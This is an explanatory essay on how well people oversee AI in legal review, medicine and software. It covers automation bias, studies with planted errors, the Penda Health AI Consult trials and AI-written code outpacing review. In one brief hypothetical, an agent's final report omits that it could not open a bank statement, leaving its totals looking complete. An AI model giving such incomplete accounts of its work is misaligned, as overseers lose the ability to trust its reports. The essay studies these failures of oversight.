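The best recent result for people assisted by AI comes from debt collection. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and court staff must check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. In Los Angeles, they have about four minutes per case. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) examined 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it. They then used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, to build an assistant that checks seven requirements and cites passages from the case file for each recommendation.

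Sixty-six law students were randomly assigned to review 12 cases each with or without the assistant, with up to ten minutes per case. Those with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average across the requirements and took 26% less time. The gains were largest where students had to search long documents for a fact. Errors about the balance owed when the original lender wrote off the debt fell by 62%, errors about the debtor's address by 48%, and errors about the last payment and the deadline for suing by 47%. Errors about whether the amounts in two court forms matched fell by only 5%.

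Instead of running a separate AI-alone group, the researchers scored the assistant's recommendations against the same answer key. Averaged over the seven requirements, the students were right about 88% of the time alone and 94% with the assistant, while the assistant alone was right 93% of the time. Students with the assistant scored one to three points higher than the assistant alone on six requirements and two points lower on matching amounts. Their overall lead is small and not statistically significant.

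Even a tie is notable here, because the assistant was better than the unaided students on every requirement, and in the meta-analysis combinations usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people. The task may explain the difference. Finding the date of a last payment in 55 pages takes minutes, but checking a highlighted quotation takes seconds, so a student could confirm or reject most recommendations without redoing the work. A doctor can't check an unexpected diagnosis that quickly.

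The study is weaker evidence on whether the AI prevents unjust judgments. Only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group concerned a case that the court should have rejected outright. Students with the assistant rejected nine of these, and students without it rejected eight. Court staff also have less time than the students had, so they might check the quotations less carefully, but they have far more experience.

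In another legal comparison, the evaluation company Vals AI tested lawyers and four AI tools on legal research. Kahn reports that the lawyers, who could use digital search tools, scored 69%, while the AI tools scored 74% to 78%. This is a reason to doubt that a lawyer working without AI is the safer choice. But no group of lawyers worked with the AI tools, so the comparison doesn't show whether a lawyer's review would raise or lower the tools' scores.

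### Why people lose part of the AI's advantage

Automation bias would pull a person's answers towards the AI's, including its mistakes. This bias can't explain why people with AI assistance do worse than an AI that is usually right, because someone who always agreed with the AI would match its score. People who do worse must be rejecting good answers or combining the AI's evidence with their own incorrectly.

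Radiologists who had help from an AI did about as well on average as those who didn't, according to research that the economist Alex Moehring presented in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. The study involved hundreds of professional radiologists and an AI that outperformed about three-quarters of them. Those who had the AI adjusted their assessments in response to its predictions, but they gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement. They also double-counted information that both they and the AI had used.

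An example with invented numbers shows how these two mistakes work. Suppose that 10% of a group of patients have a tumour, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that is nine times as common in patients with a tumour as in those without, so she multiplies the odds by nine and gets 1 to 1, or 50%. The AI's estimate, based on the same shadow, is also 50%. This adds no new information, but if she treats it as separate evidence, she multiplies the odds by nine again and gets 9 to 1, or 90%.

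Suppose instead that the AI has detected a texture she can't see, which is also nine times as common in patients with a tumour. With both findings, the correct probability is 90%. If she distrusts the AI and multiplies the odds by only three, she gets only 75%. To avoid both mistakes, she needs to know what the AI's answer is based on, as well as how often it is right.

The most accurate AI may therefore not make the best assistant. Moehring suggests that a slightly weaker model could form a better team with a radiologist if it relied on information the radiologist doesn't already have. A company that chooses its model by benchmark score alone would not take this into account.

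The person can also influence the AI. In Everett and colleagues' trial, some doctors entered their own answers before asking for the AI's opinion, although the researchers had told the AI to analyse the case independently. In a sample of those cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. The AI may have repeated some of the doctor's answers, which would make its second opinion less valuable than it seems.

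People might learn to use AI better if they found out when it was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most gave participants little chance to learn. A typical experiment lasted one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only ten papers included conditions in which participants saw the correct answer after each case.

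When people received feedback, they and the AI together scored 0.12 standard deviations above the better of the two alone, compared with 0.17 below it without feedback, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger in studies where the AI explained its answers, with a loss of 0.31 without feedback and a gain of 0.30 with it. That gain is uncertain and based on only 24 results. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways.

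If the effect is real, the 2024 average underestimates what trained people can do. It may still be a fair guide to many products. For example, a nurse who approves drafted replies rarely learns which were wrong unless a patient writes back or is harmed.

### The case for leaving the doctor out

In an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, the health-policy scholar Ezekiel Emanuel and his colleagues Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that autonomous AI may soon give better care than doctors who use AI. They expect it to be ready for some medical work by 2030. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) lists the five tasks they mean: taking a history, working out possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. Emanuel and his colleagues make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has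 not reliably beaten doctors.

Their argument starts from evidence that AI is already better at such tasks. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while doctors did so in 15.9% of a subset. In 159 simulated consultations, Google's AMIE system prescribed appropriate treatment 90% of the time and primary care doctors 37%. The essay also cites the 2024 meta-analysis and Goh and colleagues' trial. In a passage quoted by Medical Economics, it says that when AI is consistently better than people, "AI alone surpasses human-AI hybrids". By this reasoning, keeping a doctor in the loop will do more harm as AI improves.

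Emanuel said in an interview with Southwick (2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*) that if an AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it can introduce errors of their own. A doctor who catches half of such an AI's mistakes lowers the overall error rate only if they wrongly change fewer than about one in 2,000 of its correct answers, and few people are that careful.

The meta-analysis found that when the AI was better than the person, the two together tended to do worse than the AI alone. This average may not hold in every case, because most of the experiments used older systems and gave people little chance to learn. The law students working with AI did not do worse than the AI alone. A doctor can also improve on an AI's results by correcting it only when there is strong evidence against it. Error counts also don't measure how serious the errors are.

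Two of the four authors have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. This is a reason to check which studies they chose. They set aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies had used older versions of ChatGPT. That is defensible, because a new model can probably do what an old one could, and may also succeed where the old one failed.

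Critics have focused on the fact that almost all the evidence comes from written cases or simulated patients. The cardiologist Eric Topol said that AI's superiority in real medicine "remains unproven". In a written case, someone has already asked the questions, examined the patient and decided what was worth recording. The physician Robert Wachter accepted that AI will often beat doctors when it gets curated facts, but objected that patients usually don't know which facts matter. He cited an Oxford study in which AI did much worse at diagnosis when laypeople described the case to it than when it received a written summary.

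In Wachter (2026), *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the laypeople in the Oxford study were describing someone else's illness, and that one of them described the worst headache of a patient's life as a "bad headache". A real patient would have been less likely to do that. They also cite tests with actors playing patients, in which specialists judged AMIE better than doctors at drawing out symptoms and medical history.

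Their best evidence is a study of 461 real visits. An AI interviewed each patient by chat and recommended treatment, and a doctor with access to those recommendations then saw the patient. The doctors' own recommendations were worse than the AI's. This largely answers the complaint about curated facts, because the AI gathered the facts itself. The study is a weaker test of collaboration, because the doctors may not have read the AI's recommendations. An AI also can't feel an abdomen or listen to a chest by chat, so the result may not extend to illnesses that depend on a physical examination.

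Wachter now agrees that AI will eventually learn to assemble an accurate picture from a messy case. He still disagrees about what doctors contribute beyond diagnosing and choosing treatment, and about whether patients will keep valuing it. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, made a similar appeal in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), asking whether anyone with chest pain would want to be treated by a language model. Such appeals are evidence about what patients may prefer, but they don't show who makes fewer mistakes.

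A different objection applies even to the study of real visits. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* (2026), argues that the studies measure steps in care, such as choosing the right test, and that decades of work on hospital quality show that better steps don't always make patients healthier. He points to a trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. That trial tested clinicians with AI, so it weakens easy claims for supervised products as much as for autonomous ones. Emanuel accepts that too few studies have taken place in real clinics, but says such trials are hard to run because rules are lacking on approval, liability and payment for care without a doctor.

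## How often do reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

When researchers plant errors in an AI's output, reviewers often miss more than half of them. Planting errors lets researchers count the misses, which is hard to do in live use because reviewers can't record errors they don't notice.

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how often doctors catch mistakes in AI-drafted replies to patients. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care physicians around Baltimore and Washington reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained significant errors. One had a typo in the name of a medication, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

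Only five of the 20 physicians (25%) caught the ketoacidosis. According to epocrates, 13 to 15 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, so the catch rates for the other three errors were between 25% and 35%. One physician corrected all four.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent each faulty draft unedited. Since 13 to 15 missed the error, several must have edited a draft and still left the error in it. A vendor that counts edits would record those edited drafts as carefully reviewed.

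The physicians still thought well of the tool. In the survey reported in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate. Since only one physician sent no faulty message, at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe had just sent a patient a faulty one.

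Junior clinicians caught even less in a September 2026 study described in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026). They detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, or made-up claims, in medical information that the 2024 model GPT-4o had written for simulated encounters. About one in eight clinicians detected none.

### Physicians trained to distrust AI

Training in the critical evaluation of AI output did not protect physicians from AI errors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included this training. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half the physicians received the original recommendations, and the other half received a version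 in which the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six.

Physicians who received the flawed recommendations named the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. Their diagnostic reasoning scores, which also covered the evidence they cited and the next steps they proposed, averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% in the other group. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

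These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the physicians with flawed advice were right in about 62% of the cases where the AI was wrong. They did better than Biro's physicians, but some of their correct answers must have come from people who never looked at the recommendation.

The trial also had no group working without AI. Some of the physicians who got a case wrong might have made the same mistake without AI and avoided it with a correct recommendation. So the gap between the groups combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice, and automation bias explains only the harm. There was no untrained group either, so the trial shows that the course was not enough, but not how much it helped.

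### An AI that stops working

A reviewer might miss a single mistake but notice that a whole system has gone wrong. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 participants between October 2023 and May 2024. They describe all 48 as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. After reading that an AI was 96% accurate, each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of its recommendations. The researchers had edited the recommendations by hand so that 90% were right for the first ten recordings, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the third ten and none for the last ten.

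Participants' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. The AI's recommendations were wrong on all of the last ten, so participants caught 58% of those mistakes. Guessing at random between the two possible answers would have caught 50%.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly, only 18 said they had noticed a change, even though the image of the heart sound on the screen didn't match the sound in the headphones in the last ten recordings. Average trust in the AI fell from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

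Half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) had reported that this kind of "cognitive forcing" can reduce overreliance on AI, but it didn't here. On the last ten recordings, the people who judged first ended up right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group, chance may account for some of that gap, but there is no sign of a benefit.

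Participants who judged first did not become less accurate in their initial answers during the experiment, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation. Many of them heard the sound correctly and then changed their minds. Their confidence in their initial answers dropped sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy made people doubt themselves instead of the AI.

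### Experience helps, but not enough

An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues compared radiologists with different amounts of experience. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on a standard scale, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the AI, so the experiment measured how people respond to what they believe is AI advice. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

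When the AI's suggestion was correct, radiologists rated 80% to 82% of mammograms correctly, regardless of experience. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%. A hospital might therefore more than double its catch rate by having very experienced radiologists do the checking instead of inexperienced ones, but on these figures they would still miss over half of the errors.

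| Experiment | Reviewers | Share of AI output that was wrong | Right despite the AI's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 20 primary care physicians | 22% | 25–35% |
| GPT-4o trial in Pakistan | 22 AI-trained physicians | 50% | about 62% (estimate) |
| Schlicker and colleagues, last ten recordings | 48 physicians and students | 100% | 58% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 30% | 20–46% |

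The last column mixes different kinds of tasks. A reviewer choosing between "normal" and "abnormal" can overrule a wrong answer by luck, but a reviewer editing a message has to notice the problem and know what to write instead. Most products that generate text resemble the message task.

### Why reviewers miss errors, and why better AI makes it worse

Several processes can produce automation bias. One is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A physician who reads that a child probably has a stomach virus starts by asking whether a virus fits the symptoms. It fits many of them, so she may never ask what else could cause them. According to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, a fluent, coherent recommendation makes people put less effort into finding another interpretation. As models improve, the wrong answers that remain are likely to fit more of the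 facts, which makes them stronger anchors. Anchoring can't fully explain the heart-sound results, though, because people who formed their own view first did no better.

Trust also builds over a run of correct answers, which is why Dratsch and colleagues began their study with ten. An AI that is right 80% of the time has only an 11% chance of getting ten independent cases right in a row. An AI that is right 99% of the time has a 90% chance, so most new users' first impression will be that it doesn't make mistakes.

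Research summarised in *Transparent systems, opaque results* found that people depend on automation more as it becomes more reliable, but not by as much as the improvement warrants. This fits the earlier finding that doctors reject much of an AI's good advice. A reviewer can show both this under-reliance and its apparent opposite, automation bias. If she can't tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones, she will reject some good ones and accept some bad ones.

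Deferring to a good AI can be sensible. Suppose a reviewer is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is also right 80% of the time, each of them is right in half of their disagreements. If the AI is right 99% of the time, it is right in 96% of their disagreements. Unless she has another reason to doubt a particular answer, she should then defer almost every time, which means she will catch almost none of the AI's errors.

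Reviewers don't necessarily stop trusting a mistaken AI when they see results that contradict it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to decide whether to give a fictitious treatment to patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to it. The treatment worked equally well in both groups, but the physicians kept trusting the classification. In a second experiment, the treatment had no effect, and the physicians didn't notice that either.

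Vigilance, the ability to keep paying attention while little happens, can fade even in a reviewer who doesn't trust the AI. She still reads the drafts but stops checking them against the record. Biro and colleagues suspected that this had happened to the physicians in their study, because most of the drafts were fine. Their task had only 18 drafts, so it was a weak test of what happens over a working week. A nurse who reads 100 drafts a day sees an average of ten errors a day if the AI gets 10% wrong, but only one every two days if it gets 0.5% wrong.

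Finally, people miss a target more often when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have observed it mainly in visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-rayed luggage. Its strength is less clear when people check text, but a simple model shows why it could arise even in an alert reviewer.

Suppose each draft arouses a certain amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Her suspicion follows a bell curve with an average of 0 for good drafts and 2 for faulty ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. She changes a draft if her suspicion is above some threshold. If she wants as few wrong messages as possible to go out, and always repairs a faulty draft when she changes it, the best threshold is

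threshold = 1 + ½ ln((1 − p)/p)

where p is the share of drafts that are faulty and ln is the natural logarithm. The rarer faulty drafts are, the more likely it is that a given level of suspicion is a false alarm, and so the threshold rises.

| Faulty drafts | Best threshold | Catch rate | False corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.69 | 62% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 2.47 | 32% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 3.30 | 10% | 0.05% |

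The reviewer is equally good at telling faulty drafts from good ones in every row, but her catch rate falls from 62% to 10% because she needs more evidence before she acts. She could lower her threshold back to 1 and catch 84% of the errors, but she would also change 16% of the good drafts. To justify that when only 1% of drafts are faulty, she would have to consider a missed error 99 times as bad as a false correction. That may be reasonable for a message about chest pain, but few clinics would accept it for every reply.

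### False statements and missing ones

Automation bias takes two forms. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls them commission errors (following wrong advice) and omission errors (failing to act because the AI didn't prompt the user to). A false statement in a draft can cause a commission error, and a missing warning can cause an omission error.

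An AI's failure to flag a problem can mislead even experts. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* describes a study of oncologists who classified mammograms with a computer's help. A significant number took no action on abnormalities that the computer had failed to detect. When a mammogram was ambiguous, they took the absence of a prompt as reassurance that they didn't need to call the patient back.

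Biro's experiment gives little support to the idea that omissions are harder to catch than false statements. Two of the four faulty drafts missed an emergency and the other two contained wrong details, but physicians caught all four at similar rates. The experiment had only 20 physicians, so it could easily have failed to detect a real difference.

Omissions matter because they are common. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check AI-written clinical notes. Across 12,999 sentences, the hallucination rate was 1.47% and the omission rate was 3.45%, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, evaluators found false or fabricated content in 3.4% of 1,469 AI responses from African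 primary care, while about 17% did not fully address the patient's problems. If reviewers catch hallucinations and omissions equally often, most of the errors they miss will be omissions.

A reviewer often has only the AI's own account of its work to go by. Ashoo, a physician, divides checking a medical answer into three steps: whether the cited sources exist and contain what the AI attributes to them, whether the AI interpreted them correctly, and whether its conclusion follows from all of them together and suits the patient. The first step takes little time, but for the third the physician may have to read the studies and rebuild the argument herself. Reading the AI's explanation is a poor substitute, because the model generates the explanation too, and it may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

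This dependence is greater when an AI agent has carried out a long task and the reviewer reads only its final report. Suppose an agent reconciles a company's accounts but can't open one of the bank statements. If its report doesn't mention this, the totals may look complete, and the accountant reviewing it has no reason to look for the statement.

### Would reviewers do better in real work?

With so few participants, each catch rate is imprecise. Five catches out of 20 is 25%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 49%. Even so, experiments in different countries and on different tasks have all found that many experts follow wrong advice. In a much larger one, according to Dovetail's *Avoiding the moral crumple zone*, researchers gave hundreds of clinicians a deliberately biased AI to help diagnose the cause of hospital patients' acute breathing problems. The clinicians' accuracy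 fell by 11 points, even when the AI explained its answers.

*Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* reports that, in a study of an older diagnostic system, clinicians gave up their own correct decision for the computer's wrong advice in 6% of cases. This is a share of all cases, not of the computer's mistakes, so it would be low for a system that is seldom wrong even if clinicians caught few of its mistakes. It also leaves out clinicians who had no correct decision to give up and failed to spot the computer's mistake.

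The planted errors were also more frequent than most real ones, making up between 22% and 50% of the AI's output over a whole session. A reviewer who meets fewer errors will probably catch a smaller share of them, because of fading vigilance and the prevalence effect, so real reviewers may do worse than these experiments suggest. The total harm would still be lower, as there are fewer errors to miss.

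Real errors may be more common than they look. If 1.47% of sentences contain a hallucination and these occur independently, a 20-sentence note has a 26% chance of containing at least one. Clinicians judged 44% of the hallucinations to be significant, so the chance of at least one significant hallucination is about 12%. Hallucinations probably cluster in difficult notes, so the true share of affected notes is likely lower. Still, a planted error rate of 22% is not absurd for long documents.

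A more serious concern is that the errors researchers plant may not be typical of current models. These models rarely misspell a drug's name, for example, and the mistakes they usually make may be easier or harder to spot than the planted ones. Biro and colleagues called for research into which errors language models are likely to make and when.

The patients were also fictitious, so the participants had nothing at stake. A physician who answers her own patient may know the child has been losing weight, can check the chart or call, and will face the consequences of her answer. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that measuring how far clinicians follow an AI misses much of how they use it successfully, and calls for tests that resemble real clinical work.

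*Black Box Warning* cites a study of real treatment in which software had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from electrocardiograms. Clinicians caught about three-quarters of the errors, a larger share than reviewers caught in any of the experiments with planted errors. But they still accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10%. The clinicians could check the software's reading directly against the tracing, much as the law students could check a highlighted quotation.

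Higher stakes may not make people more careful. The junior clinicians who reviewed GPT-4o's output were no better at detecting hallucinations when the clinical stakes were higher, though those stakes were also fictitious. When the stakes are real, a doctor who worries about being sued has a reason to check the AI's answer, but also a reason not to overrule it. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research finding that disagreeing with an AI could put doctors at greater risk of losing a malpractice suit.

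## What has AI assistance done in working clinics and software teams?

In live use, AI assistance has improved clinicians' notes, sped up customer service and helped programmers produce far more code. Researchers have not yet shown that it helps more patients recover or resolves more customers' problems, and the available measures of code quality are too coarse to show whether the code is better. The main studies compare people who have AI with people who don't, and none included a group in which the AI worked without human oversight.

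### An AI that checks the clinician

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship, see most of the patients, often with no specialist to consult. In Penda's AI Consult system, the clinical officer makes the decisions and the AI checks them, which is the reverse of what most vendors mean by human oversight.

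When the clinical officer finishes entering an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medication, the software sends everything recorded so far to a language model. The model's instructions include Kenyan treatment guidelines and examples of good and bad entries. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds. Green means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can click or ignore. Red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before going on, but they can leave the decision unchanged.

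Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer interviewed for Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. A yellow alert from the AI tool prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

### Fewer errors on paper

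Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 of the clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given half the clinicians at each clinic access to AI Consult, which then used GPT-4o. In the main study period, clinicians with access made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in relative terms. The published figures imply that clinicians with access still made diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits, compared with 35% for those without, and treatment errors in about 49%, compared with 57%.

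To count errors, 108 physicians, including 29 from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 randomly sampled visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether there was an error only somewhat more often than expected by chance. Random disagreement of this kind tends to hide a real difference rather than create one. A bigger concern is that the raters saw only the notes, and clinicians with AI wrote longer ones. If a clinician asked about a symptom but didn't write it down, the raters could have wrongly counted that as an omission.

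The benefit also depended on getting clinicians to act on the alerts. AI Consult ran silently for clinicians without access, so the researchers could see which warnings they would have received. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, and treatment errors were only 4% lower with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda then coached clinicians individually and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell to 20% among clinicians with access and stayed at 40% among those without. Penda had also made the software faster and adjusted the alerts, so coaching may not explain the whole drop.

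One patient in each group died in a case that staff reported as a safety concern. AI Consult produced red alerts in both cases, but nobody could see them in the group without access. The patient in the group with access was an infant with low oxygen. The alerts recommended giving oxygen, but red alerts were not yet reliably visible, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the AI's advice caused harm. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

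### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a later trial, funded by the Gates Foundation and designed mainly to measure patient outcomes. From April to July 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, which still used GPT-4o. They enrolled 9,691 patients and telephoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment failure meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Physicians who didn't know whether the clinician had used AI judged each reported case.

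Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The data are therefore compatible with anything from 45% lower odds to 8% higher.

The raw and adjusted figures can show opposite effects if the two groups attended different clinics. An invented example with two clinics shows how.

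| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 90 of 3,000 (3%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

The AI group does better at each clinic but worse overall because most of its patients attended the clinic where failures are common, a reversal statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal in their own data, but their groups were unevenly spread across clinics in this way. Zimmerman supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the other group's, while Pipeline supplied 2% and 13%. The AI group had the lower estimated failure rate at 14 of the 16 clinics.

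The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it is still uncertain. Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The 23% is a decrease in the adjusted odds of failure, and the count of failures was slightly higher with AI. The researchers planned the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

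### Why better notes may not mean healthier patients

The independent physicians also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits in the trial. Notes written with AI had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and completeness. These better ratings might not show up in the failure rate for several reasons.

Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does. In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in about half of the visits, but only about 4% of the patients who answered a follow-up call said they were not feeling better. Prescribing an antibiotic for a cold is a mistake, but the cold still goes away. Other mistakes take longer than 14 days to do harm. Untreated high blood pressure, for example, may cause no symptoms for years.

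Some of the improvement may also have been in the wording of the notes rather than in the care, because AI Consult let clinicians copy its suggestions into the record. The trial found little change in specific decisions. Clinicians with AI were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly in patients with a fever or to diagnose high blood pressure, although some of these comparisons involved few patients.

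Whether patients seek care elsewhere after a visit can also be a misleading measure of the care they received. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medication sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medication. Patients may have been more satisfied when they left with the drugs they expected. A product that stopped unnecessary prescriptions could therefore look worse if it were judged by visits to other clinics.

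### Good advice, mostly not followed in full

The trial's expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts, the AI's most serious warnings, to find out whether clinicians used them well. It rated about 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate (49.4% definitely and 42.4% mostly), 4.0% as neutral, and 4.2% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified.

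Outright refusals can't account for most of the 716 unjustified decisions, because there were only 232 refusals. At least 289 of the unjustified decisions must have come from clinicians who followed only part of the advice, even if the experts objected to every refusal and to all 195 cases in which the clinician followed the advice fully.

On these ratings, clinicians who followed every red alert would probably have made far fewer decisions that the experts objected to. This suggests that Penda's patients benefited less from the AI than they could have. However, the experts judged written records, and a clinician may have known that the patient couldn't afford a test or had already refused it. One clinician in the 2025 study complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

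The alerts are also weaker evidence for letting the AI run the whole visit. They cover only cases that the AI classed as serious problems, and an AI running the visit would also have to get the other cases right. In the 2025 study, physicians found diagnostic errors in 20.5% of visits where the AI's final rating of the diagnosis was green, and treatment errors in 33.6% of those where its final rating of the treatment was green. The AI also depended on what the clinician had asked, examined and typed, so although it could recommend checking the infant's heart, Njeri had to listen to the heart herself.

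The trial had no group of patients for whom the AI's recommendation took effect without a clinician's decision. A Chinese hospital trial also didn't test the value of review, because its staff helped patients use a chatbot but didn't check the chatbot's output. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no significant difference between patients who used the chatbot alone before seeing a specialist and patients who used it with staff support.

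Current models would probably give better advice than GPT-4o, but that wouldn't by itself make clinicians more likely to follow it.

### Twice the code, with less human review

In software, AI has moved from suggesting lines of code to writing most of it. A programmer usually submits a change as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can comment on before it becomes part of the product. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of completed pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

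Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting up their work, because the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of other developers at the company in the same months. They estimate that individual use accounts for an increase of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, and they can't tell how much of it came from AI.

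The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, did not rise. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but reverts are a crude measure. Somebody has to notice a problem, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change rather than repair it. Reverts therefore leave out security holes that nobody has found and bugs fixed with a new change. Code that works today but is hard to understand may cause trouble only when someone has to alter it.

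The number of reverts can grow even when their share of pull requests holds steady. The study estimated that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer's reverts rose about 1.4 times, while total pull requests rose 1.8 times and bug fixes rose 2.6 times. The researchers couldn't tell whether the bug fixes repaired old faults or new ones introduced by AI, although developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks.

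Meanwhile, the company's safeguards changed. The total number of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half.

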